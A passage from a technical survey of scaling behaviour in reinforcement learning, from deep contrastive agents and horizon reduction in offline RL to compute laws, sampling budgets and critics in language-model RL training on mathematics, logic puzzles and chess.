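Another approach is to divide the range of possible returns into bins and have the network predict a probability for each, instead of a single value. If the bins stand for returns of 0, 10 and 20 and have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the estimated value is 11. The network then learns by minimizing cross-entropy, as a language model does. The gradient at each output is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1, whereas with squared error, a target that is wrong by 1,000 produces a gradient 1,000 times larger than one that is wrong by 1.

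In SimbaV2, replacing the classification loss with squared error lowered the score from 0.892 to 0.846. The test used three runs per task and the uncertainty intervals overlap, so it is unclear how much the classification loss helps.

A mixture of experts replaces one large layer with several parallel subnetworks and a learned rule for dividing the work between them. *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (2024) used this design in value-based agents. *Stop Regressing* (2024) then compared classification and squared-error losses in such networks on 20 Atari games, where adding experts raises performance even though simply adding parameters lowers it. Classification beat squared error by a roughly constant factor from one expert to eight, which in a power law means a better coefficient but the same exponent.

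Removing parameters can also improve performance. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier work that did this by gradually removing small weights from wide value networks. The original networks weren't using their capacity well, so their parameter count was a poor measure of their effective size.

### Agents with up to 1,024 layers

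Most of these remedies make networks wider, but *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) made them deeper, using contrastive reinforcement learning. The agent receives a goal, such as a position in a maze, and its critic learns to identify which future state came from the same attempt as a given state and action. This is a classification problem whose correct answers come from recorded experience, so the critic doesn't bootstrap.

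The networks used residual connections, layer normalisation and a smooth activation function. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that an agent spent near its goal, along with the training time:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Hours, 4 layers | Hours, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 5.1 | 24.0 |
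| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 2.1 | 11.7 |
| Humanoid | 13 | 649 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 12.5 | 50.3 |

In a U-shaped humanoid maze, performance kept rising up to 1,024 layers, where training took 134 hours, compared with 3 hours for four layers. The actor had at most 512 layers because its training became unstable beyond that. Adding depth also increased capacity with fewer parameters than adding width. On three tasks, a network with 8 layers of 256 units beat a much larger one with 4 layers of 2,048. The number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to depth and with the square of width. Wang and colleagues state this relation the wrong way round, but their parameter counts confirm it.

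These gains often came in jumps at particular depths rather than following a smooth law. Performance jumped at 8 layers in the ant's big maze and at 64 in the humanoid's U-shaped maze, as the agents acquired new behaviour. With a 4-layer network, the humanoid threw itself toward the goal, while with 16 layers it walked. A curve fitted to the shallower networks could easily fail to predict such a jump.

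Wang and colleagues also tested whether deep networks learn better or just collect better data. They trained a deep and a shallow network on experience collected by a third agent. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the third agent was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore improved learning only when the data covered enough of the environment.

Three TD methods gained nothing from more than four layers, which suggests that the learning objective, as well as the architecture, affects whether depth helps. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping, because the contrastive method also uses a different loss and kind of critic. Larger batches helped deep contrastive agents much more than shallow ones, even without TD targets. This complicates the account of TD-overfitting, because the link between network size and useful batch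 size may have a more general cause.

The benefit of depth mostly disappeared when the agents learned from a fixed dataset. In two of three such tests, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply lowered performance.

### When more data stops helping

Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset, removes exploration and makes the amount of data easy to control. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether data alone was enough to solve hard tasks. They generated up to a billion transitions per task, 1,000 times the usual amount. The tasks were to rearrange eight cubes, guide a humanoid through a giant maze, and solve two versions of the puzzle Lights Out with a robot arm.

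None of four standard methods solved all the tasks. Success rates often levelled off far below 100%, and all four methods failed completely on the task with eight cubes. The same methods generally improved with data on tasks with only two cubes or a smaller puzzle. Networks of up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the default size, helped on some tasks but didn't solve them. Transformers, more regularisation, different batch sizes or learning rates, and five times as much training didn't solve them either. In an early trial, a classification loss didn't significantly improve results.

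Park and colleagues argue that long horizons can keep larger networks from helping. Each temporal-difference (TD) update copies some error from the next state's estimate, and these errors can accumulate along the whole route to the goal. They tested this on a combination lock task with 256 to 4,096 states in a row. At each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the end.

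They compared ordinary DQN, whose targets use one real reward, with a version whose targets add up 64 real rewards before using an estimate:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{63} r_{63} + \gamma^{64}\,V(s_{64})$$

With 4,096 states, information from the goal passes through about 4,096 estimates in the first case and 64 in the second. If each estimate added an error of 0.01, the total could reach 41 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. At the first state, the right and wrong actions differ in value by only 1, so an error of 41 could easily hide the difference.

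The measurements fit this account. One-step DQN got worse faster than the 64-step version as the lock grew longer, and its errors increased with distance from the goal. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step estimates were much further from the true values, so a developer who watched only the training loss would miss the problem. Larger networks and lower learning rates brought little or no improvement.

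Shortening the horizon also helped on the robotics tasks, even with networks of the default size. Multi-step targets alone substantially improved results on many tasks. Splitting the policy into one part that chooses a nearby subgoal and another that reaches it helped on different tasks, including the one with eight cubes. SHARSA, which shortens the horizon in both ways, was the only method in the study to make real progress on all four tasks.

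This comparison is stronger evidence than the contrast between two cubes and eight, because adding cubes changes more than the horizon. But no method reached 100% on every task, and more data sometimes lowered performance even with the shorter horizon. Multi-step targets also assume that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning only from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. Shortening the horizon reduces one source of error but adds another, and the best length depends on the task.

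### A property of reinforcement learning or of the method?

A failure to improve with size is due to the architecture if changing only the architecture removes it. The decline of SAC with larger plain networks is a clear case. A failure is due to the algorithm if a different training target removes it on the same task with the same network, as multi-step targets partly did for Park and colleagues. Only a failure that persists under every method would be inherent to reinforcement learning. Weisz and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound of this kind, but it applies only to the hardest tasks in a class.

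The open question is therefore whether, for a given family of tasks, some practical combination of algorithm and architecture makes performance improve predictably with parameters, data and compute. Performance does improve predictably with network size on some tasks and over a limited range. Fu and colleagues fitted their laws using BRO and SimbaV2 networks, and validation error fell as these networks grew. On tasks with long horizons, researchers have found methods that improve further, but no law that predicts by how much.

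The evidence is weakest for problem size, because most tests of the new architectures compare different tasks instead of one task at many sizes. Multi-catch would allow a direct test. Wide Q-networks failed there at 32 boards, and repeating the experiment with normalised residual networks would help to show whether the architecture caused the failure.

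## Reinforcement learning applied to language models

An agent in Craftax or multi-catch starts with a random network and has to discover which actions earn rewards. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on text, so it can already solve some of the problems it will practise on, which makes exploration much easier. Researchers have fitted smooth curves to this training.

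### Learning from checked answers

Developers choose problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model writes several solutions to each problem. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and one complete solution is an episode. The reward usually comes only at the end of the episode, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

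Most of the scaling studies use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm without a critic. It compares each solution with the others for the same problem by computing an advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

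A model that chose tokens at random would practically never write a correct solution, just as random actions practically never cross a large Deep Sea grid. Pretraining removes most of this difficulty. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, that chance is only 1.6%, so exploration is still hard on problems the model rarely solves. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on problems that it had failed 128 times in a row. Sampling more solutions per problem helped it solve a wider range of problems, but lowered its average reward.

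Much of the effect of reinforcement learning is to make a language model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 16% to 33%, but the number of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 27 to 25. The fall is weak evidence that the model lost an ability, because the original model had solved one of the two missing problems only three times and the other only once. On BoxNet, a task where the original model rarely succeeded, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt, and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

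### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to look for a law that predicts the result of longer training. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, they propose

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

- $R(C)$ is the pass rate, the average share of correct solutions, after training compute $C$.
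- $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start.
- $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the pass rate plotted against the logarithm of compute. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out of training, with 16 solutions per problem. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rose quickly and didn't follow the curve reliably.

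In their largest test, they fitted the law to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued training to 100,000. They also fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours for Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta's Llama 4 family, and continued training to 45,000. Both models stayed close to the predicted curves.

These tests are less demanding than the number of GPU-hours suggests, because they mostly cover the flat end of the curve. The fit for the smaller model has $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$ GPU-hours. By this fit, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and should have made 98% by 100,000. The predicted improvement between those two points is at most 0.03 in pass rate, whatever the starting pass rate, while Khatri and colleagues put the error in their estimates of the ceiling at about 0.02.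 The result is good evidence that the improvement was levelling off, but little evidence of how well the law would forecast a run from its steep part. The extrapolation also covers only a factor of two in compute, compared with 100 for the A2C agents in Starpilot and Craftax.

The ceiling was still a useful prediction, because another formula missed it. A power law of the form $R = A - D/C^B$, fitted to the same data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, gave a ceiling of 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered it to 0.74, whereas the sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. (The search for the best sigmoid considered only ceilings from 0.45 to 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0, but its estimates were well inside that range.) The two formulas agree late in training. When $C$ is much larger than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the sigmoid becomes

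$$R(C) \approx A - (A-R_0)\left(\frac{C_{\text{mid}}}{C}\right)^B$$

so the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks as a power law, much as a language model's loss approaches its floor in the Chinchilla formula.

### A straight line as the alternative

Other researchers, and some developers in their published training curves, describe performance as rising in a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

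$$R(C) = R_0 + b\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $b$ is the gain in pass rate from each tenfold increase in compute, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the compute at which the predicted pass rate equals the starting pass rate. This log-linear law has no upper limit, so with enough compute it predicts a pass rate above 100%.

Suppose a sigmoid has $R_0 = 0.2$, $A = 0.6$ and $B = 1$. At its midpoint the pass rate is 0.4, and the slope is $B(A-R_0)/4 = 0.1$ per unit of natural logarithm, or about 0.23 per tenfold increase in compute. The table compares the curve with the straight line that touches it there:

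| Compute relative to the midpoint | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.467 | 0.469 |
| 10 | 0.564 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 0.596 | 0.861 |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 1.091 |

The line passes 100% after about 2.6 tenfold increases in compute, while the curve never exceeds 60%. But at twice the midpoint's compute, they differ by less than 0.3 percentage points, which no practical evaluation could detect.

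Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the two laws on real training runs. They trained one copy of their model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. On separate benchmarks, each law explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the data it was fitted to. Predictions for the later steps were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning, where individual scores moved erratically.

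Neither law fit better overall. Changing a tenth of the training data changed which one fit better: the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the model with added coding problems levelled off and followed the sigmoid more closely.

The fitted ceilings were often uninformative, because a ceiling can't be estimated reliably from a run that hasn't started to level off. For the mathematics-only model, the ceiling was 1.0, the highest value allowed, on both the MATH500 mathematics benchmark and the LiveCodeBench coding benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, the fitted midpoint was beyond a million GPU-hours. For the other model, fits to the same LiveCodeBench scores gave a ceiling of 0.485 when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they counted training steps.

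Cheng, Huang and colleagues also offer a theory of why both formulas fit. In their model, training mainly changes how often the language model chooses each of its existing strategies, and both formulas approximate the resulting rise in reward over a short enough range. The derivation assumes a single training problem and equal initial probabilities for all valid strategies, so it describes real training only roughly.

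### Raising the ceiling or getting there faster

A change to the training method may raise the sigmoid's ceiling $A$, or it may leave $A$ unchanged and help the model approach it sooner, through a larger $B$ or a smaller $C_{\text{mid}}$. A method that looks better in a short test can therefore have a lower ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues first changed one part of a basic method at a time. The largest reported gain came from higher numerical precision. Their system used one program to generate solutions and another to train on them, and rounding made the two compute slightly different probabilities for each token. Computing the final layer with 32-bit numbers reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some loss functions also led to clearly higher ceilings than others.

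They then combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were now within about 0.02 of each other, including that of the run without the precision fix. The runs differed mainly in speed. For example, going back to an older loss function lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. A choice that sets the ceiling in one method may therefore hardly affect it in another. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of a system that writes solutions continuously during training. The main text describes the benefit as mostly higher speed, while an appendix lists the system among the few choices that move the ceiling.

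Three changes raised the ceiling even in the combined method:

| Training run | Ceiling $A$ | Midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters, batch size 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Longer solutions, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

The larger batch and the longer solutions both slow the early gains. If the starting pass rate is between 0 and 0.3, the fitted curves imply that the larger batch overtakes the smaller one only after roughly 40,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. An error of 0.02 in either curve's ceiling would shift the crossover point considerably. A developer with 10,000 GPU-hours should still choose the smaller batch, but a comparison at that budget is not a reliable guide to what works best at 100,000.

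All of this applies only when training stays stable. One widely used version of GRPO broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more solutions exceeded the length limit and were cut off. A curve fitted to the earlier part of that run would not have predicted the decline.

### Larger models gain more from the same training

Scout matched the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured the effect of size more systematically. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and fitted the error rate $L$, which is 1 minus the pass rate:

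$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

For a given number of parameters $N$, the error falls as a power law in compute with exponent $k(N)$. The exponent rises with model size toward a limit, $K_{\max}$, and reaches half of it at $N_0$ parameters. A fit to the base models of up to 32 billion parameters gives a $K_{\max}$ of 0.152 and an $N_0$ of 17.4 billion. With these values, ten times as much compute reduces the error by 1% for the smallest model, 10% for one with 7 billion parameters and 20% for one with 32 billion. The reduction approaches 30% as model size increases further. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts a reduction of 25%, and the measured exponent was close to the predicted one.

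This predicts how fast a larger model improves but not how well it performs, because the paper gives no formula for the intercept $E(N)$. The largest model is also not always the best choice for a given amount of compute. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at equal compute because each of its updates used less compute, so it could make more of them.

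Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 models. As in video games, the form of the law carried over better than its constants. The same formula fitted well, but the constants differed, with the limit $K_{\max}$ at 0.074, about half the value for the comparable Qwen models.

Unlike the sigmoid, this power law has no ceiling below perfect performance, so it can't hold indefinitely if Khatri and colleagues are right about saturation. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit a more flexible formula with an S-shaped curve and a minimum error for each model size. It also fits the data, but to predict the 72-billion-parameter model's results, they had to adjust two constants using those same results.

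With the total number of training examples fixed, using each problem up to 25 times gave about the same final error as using more problems fewer times, but 100 repetitions caused overfitting. Moderate repetition did little harm, probably because the model writes new solutions each time, so a repeated problem still provides new data. The models improved mostly in mathematics. Scores on coding and science questions hardly changed, and some of the larger models became worse at logic puzzles, so a law fitted to mathematics does not predict general ability.

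### How to divide the sampling budget

Writing solutions takes much of the computation, which raises an allocation question that pretraining doesn't have. Cheng, Xie and colleagues write the sampling budget, measured in solutions, as

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems in a batch, $n$ the number of solutions per problem and $M$ the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, a budget of about a million solutions allows 4,096 updates with 8 solutions per problem, or 64 updates with 512.

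They used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare such divisions on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best $n$ grew with the budget and then levelled off. On easy problems, which the original model solved 30% to 60% of the time, it levelled off at about 512, with no further gain from using up to 2,048 solutions. On hard problems, which the model solved at most once in 16 attempts, the best $n$ was smaller. The model found no correct solution to many of those problems, so making more updates on the ones it did solve worked better.

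On easy problems, extra solutions mainly made the model more consistent, raising the share of problems it solved in all four attempts. On hard problems, they mainly raised the share it solved in at least one of four attempts. Extra solutions also reduced interference between problems. With few solutions per problem, training left some easy problems almost unsolved while others improved, similar to the competition between skills in ray interference.

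The number of problems per batch, $B_p$, mattered less than the number of solutions per problem, $n$. On the easy set, the validation reward varied over a range of 9.2% when $n$ changed and 1.9% when $B_p$ changed. On the hard set the ranges were 3.1% and 2.2%, and the best division changed irregularly during training. Khatri and colleagues found that $n$ had little effect, but they tried only values from 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed.

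Cheng, Xie and colleagues also recommend scaling the learning rate with the square root of the total batch size, $B_p \times n$. A rate of $10^{-6}$ for 1,024 solutions would thus rise to $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ for 8,192. Training was slower with a constant rate and unstable with one proportional to batch size. The saturation point of $n$ has no comparable rule because it varied with the model and the number of training problems. It fell from 512 to 256 when 500 problems were used instead of 6,000.

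### When a critic pays off

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed solution is penalized along with the wrong ones. PPO, an actor-critic method, can reward or penalize steps individually because its critic estimates the chance of success from each point in the text. The critic makes each update less noisy, but it requires extra compute, and its errors can bias the updates.

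Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs at Scale AI, 96 of them with language models. If a method estimates the gradient from $B$ solutions, they show that the expected agreement between the direction of its estimate and the true direction is about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where 1 is perfect agreement. The constant $c$ measures how well the method's average estimate points in the right direction, and $\nu$ measures its noise. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 solutions per batch, PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO 0.30. With 10,000 they score 0.80 and 0.95, because a larger batch averages out noise but can't correct the critic's errors. The two methods are equal at a batch size of 1,500.

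The experiments broadly followed this pattern. The researchers varied how much PPO relied on its critic instead of on the final reward, and compared the methods on two simulated control tasks, on mathematics and on multi-step work in a computer terminal. The table gives the batch size from which GRPO led or drew level:

| Task | Against PPO with heavy reliance on the critic | Against PPO with light reliance |
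|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | leads from 4 | leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | leads from 65,536 | level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | leads from 16 | leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | level from 256 | still behind at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | leads from 1,024 | level from 256 |
| Terminal work | not tested | level at 2,048 |

GRPO generally needed larger batches on longer tasks, except on HalfCheetah with heavy reliance on the critic, where it caught up at a much smaller batch size with 200 steps than with 25. Wei and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, GRPO's noise $\nu$ grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. This resembles the linear effect of the horizon that Hilton and colleagues measured on MNIST.

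A critic is therefore most useful when a developer can use only small batches. Once the batch is large enough for GRPO to match PPO, GRPO takes less compute because it has no second network to train, so the method that does better in a small-scale comparison could be less efficient at a large scale.

The exact crossover points are less certain for language models than for the control tasks. The terminal experiments used one training run per setting, and the models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters. PPO also had an advantage in the comparison because its critic received information hidden from the model, including the correct answer and a worked solution in mathematics. GRPO may catch up sooner if the critic has no worked solutions.

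## Language models trained on synthetic tasks of adjustable difficulty

With artificial tasks, researchers can double the length of every problem and see how much more training a model needs, which they can't do with mathematics benchmarks drawn from fixed collections. In *Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles that can be generated at any depth to measure how training time grows with depth. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to vary how much pretraining a model gets before reinforcement learning.

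### Building a puzzle backwards

The puzzle generator is called ScaleLogic. Each puzzle lists facts and rules, followed by four candidate conclusions, and the model has to pick the only one that follows. The generator works backwards from the conclusions:

1. It picks four statements, such as "Alice is warm", as candidates.
2. For each candidate it invents a rule that would prove it ("if Alice is furry, then Alice is warm"), then a rule that would prove the new premise, and so on until the proof is $D$ rules deep. The premises at the bottom become given facts.
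3. It leaves one of the four proofs intact. In each of the others it deletes one randomly chosen fact or rule or, if the logic includes "not", sometimes reverses a statement instead.
4. It adds up to five irrelevant rules, shuffles everything and replaces the properties with random five-letter words, so that knowledge of the world doesn't help.

Every statement has only one proof, so one break makes a candidate unprovable. Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 puzzles from each configuration with an automatic theorem prover and found no wrong labels. The model gets 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, with no credit for correct intermediate steps.

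The logic can be chosen independently of the depth. The simplest of five logics has only if-then rules, so a proof is a chain. Adding "and" gives rules with two premises, both of which need proof. With "not" added, the model must also track whether each statement is affirmed or denied. With "or", a rule may prove that Alice is a cat or a dog without proving which, and the model must rule one out or show that both lead to the same conclusion. The richest logic adds "for all" rules, which apply to anyone and can be used more than once in a proof.

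If every rule had two premises, a full proof tree of depth 24 would have nearly 17 million facts at the bottom. The generator avoids this by capping the number of rules in a puzzle at $4D$, so the amount of text grows roughly in proportion to depth. The results therefore don't apply to proofs whose size grows exponentially.

### A power law in reasoning depth

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. For each logic and each maximum depth $D$, Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy on puzzles spread evenly over depths 1 to $D$. They counted the training steps $T$ each copy needed to correctly answer 90% of 1,000 new puzzles from the same mix, and fitted $T = aD^{\gamma}$. The table also gives their fits for training compute in FLOPs.

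| Logic | Largest depth | Exponent $\gamma$, steps | Steps when depth doubles | Exponent, FLOPs | FLOPs when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then only | 96 | 1.05 | 2.1 times | 1.44 | 2.7 times |
| Adding "and" | 28 | 1.67 | 3.2 times | 2.26 | 4.8 times |
| Adding "not" | 28 | 1.77 | 3.4 times | 2.26 | 4.8 times |
| Adding "or" | 20 | 2.11 | 4.3 times | 2.62 | 6.1 times |
| Adding "for all" | 14 | 2.60 | 6.1 times | 3.12 | 8.7 times |

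With if-then rules, each extra level of depth adds about the same number of steps, much like each extra board in multi-catch. In the richest logic, the model needed 98 steps for depth 8 and 414 for depth 14.

Counting steps understates how fast compute grows with depth. Each step uses the same number of puzzles and solutions, but deeper puzzles have longer prompts and the model writes longer solutions to them. Dividing the FLOP law by the step law shows that compute per step grows roughly as $D^{0.4}$ to $D^{0.6}$, so doubling the depth multiplies the compute per step by 1.3 to 1.5. Wang and colleagues prefer to count steps because this separates the speed of learning from the length of the text. The FLOP exponents are the relevant ones for a developer planning a compute budget.

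Each fit uses six to nine depths, mostly with one training run per depth. An exponential fits worse than a power law in all five logics. In the richest logic, the best exponential overshoots the measured 414 steps at depth 14 by about a quarter. This is reasonable evidence of polynomial growth over this range, in contrast to the exponential growth with board size in Hex. The two formulas give widely different results far beyond this range. At depth 28, the power law gives about 2,500 steps and the exponential about 45,000.

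The exponents also depend somewhat on the range of depths fitted. With "and", the exponent is 1.47 for depths 6 to 14 and 1.67 when the fit extends to depth 28. Between depths 14 and 24, steps rose from 32 to 95, a local exponent of about 2.0. Part of this increase may come from the learning rate, which rose gradually over the first ten steps. The run at depth 6 finished in nine steps, before the learning rate reached its full value. With "or", the exponent falls from 2.28 for depths up to 14 to 2.11 when depth 20 is included.

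The 90% target is an average over all depths up to $D$. A model that solved the shallowest 87% of puzzles and guessed on the rest would pass, so $T$ doesn't measure how long it takes to master depth $D$ itself.

### Why richer logics are harder

Richer logics produce longer prompts, but prompt length does not seem to explain their higher exponents. If-then puzzles of depth up to 96 averaged about 3,000 tokens and took 80 steps to learn, while puzzles of depth up to 8 in the richest logic averaged 744 tokens and took 98 steps. Wang and colleagues also added empty phrases such as "and True" and "or False" to the if-then rules, and the exponent hardly changed (0.98, compared with 1.06 for the plain rules at the same depths). The difficulty therefore seems to come from what the operators require the model to do, though no theory yet derives the exponents.

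The number of candidate conclusions is another measure of problem size. At depth 8 in the richest logic, training steps grew as the number of candidates raised to the power 1.41. They grew faster with depth, with an exponent of 2.60.

### Curricula, algorithms and models

In multi-catch, larger networks sped up learning without measurably changing the exponent. In ScaleLogic, the order of the training puzzles changes the exponent itself. Wang and colleagues compared three training mixes in the logic with "and", using three runs per depth:

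- **A curriculum** started with depths up to 8 and added four more levels whenever recent accuracy reached 70%. Its exponent was 1.33.
- **An even mix** of all depths from the start gave 1.70.
- **Only the deepest puzzles** gave 2.36, with the most variation between runs.

Quadrupling the depth would multiply the steps by about 6 with the curriculum and by 26 with only the deepest puzzles. A curriculum also lowered the exponent in the richest logic, from 2.60 to 2.30.

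The choice of algorithm had a similar effect. The main experiments used DAPO, a version of GRPO that discards puzzles whose sampled solutions are all right or all wrong, since these provide no training signal. Its exponent was 1.70 in the logic with "and", compared with 2.05 for plain GRPO and 1.65 for GSPO, a variant that adjusts whole solutions instead of individual tokens. The comparison somewhat favors DAPO, because the step count excludes the extra solutions it generates to replace the discarded ones.

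The logics ranked in the same order on other models. For Qwen3-8B, the exponents ranged from 0.99 to 2.53 and were slightly lower than those of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in every logic. Ministral 3B, from a different developer, had exponents of 0.87, 1.37 and 1.39 for the three simplest logics. All of these models are small, and Ministral 3B, the smallest, had lower exponents than both Qwen models, so the differences don't establish a trend with size.

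### Transfer to ordinary benchmarks

Wang and colleagues found that training on the puzzles also improved the models' average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks. The original Qwen3-4B averaged 49.4%, and after 414 steps of training on the richest logic it averaged 60.1%, a gain of 10.7 points. Training on if-then puzzles never raised the average above 52.0%. After about 100 steps in each logic, the gains ranged from 2.3 points for if-then rules to 6.3 for the richest logic, although each step generally takes more computation on the richer puzzles.

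The gains required rewards for correct answers. At depth 8 in the richest logic, random rewards lowered the benchmark average by 1.3 points, and rewards for correct formatting alone left it unchanged. Supervised training on written proofs raised puzzle accuracy to 97%, compared with 90% for reinforcement learning, but lowered the benchmark average to 24%.

Models trained on puzzles of depth up to 12 or 14 did progressively worse on deeper ones and were close to guessing at about three times their training depth.

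### How pretraining affects reinforcement learning in chess

The ScaleLogic experiments start from language models that are already trained, so they can't show how much the earlier training matters. Shen and colleagues controlled every stage by training small language models on chess. They pretrained the models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples that list possible continuations before choosing one, and then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution.

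They fitted a joint law to 36 runs with models of 20 to 680 million parameters:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,P)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{10^{20}}$$

Here $R$ is the share of fairly hard puzzles that the model solves on a single attempt, $L$ is its pretraining loss on human games, $N$ its number of parameters, $P$ the number of pretraining tokens, and $C$ the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in FLOPs. The function $f$ gives the pass rate at $10^{20}$ FLOPs, and $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

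The fitted $f$ is $0.031 + 130\,e^{-12.85L}$, so reducing the pretraining loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the pass rate at $10^{20}$ FLOPs from 14% to 24%. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens also makes reinforcement learning more productive, adding about 1.7 percentage points to $g$. Model size has a smaller effect on $g$.

When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was 0.019 in pass rate. Predicting all the runs of the largest model from the three smaller sizes raised the error to 0.048, about three times the error for any other size. The law predicts the overall level of a run's pass rate better than it predicts how the pass rate rises during training. In more than half of the runs, a flat line at the run's own average fit better than the law's prediction from model size and data, partly because many of the curves are nearly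 flat.

A similar pattern appeared in a language model of about one billion parameters trained on mathematical text. Of the versions pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, those with more pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning and reached higher pass rates.

### Dividing compute, and where the chess law breaks down

Combining the joint law with a Chinchilla-type formula for the pretraining loss gives the best split of a total budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% at budgets where a 50-million-parameter model is best to about 28% at budgets where a 680-million-parameter model is best. The exact percentages are uncertain because the predicted pass rate changes little near the optimum, but the upward trend held when Shen and colleagues allowed for this.

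The best division also depends on the goal. If models get 16 attempts at each puzzle and need only one success, reinforcement learning hardly helps the larger ones, and more pretraining is often the better use of compute.

The law predicts impossible pass rates if extended far enough in either direction. For example, if a model solves 14% of the puzzles at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and gains 4 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, the formula gives −2% at $10^{16}$ FLOPs. Shen and colleagues prevent this by using the estimated pass rate before reinforcement learning as the minimum prediction. Like any log-linear law, the formula also exceeds 100% with enough compute.

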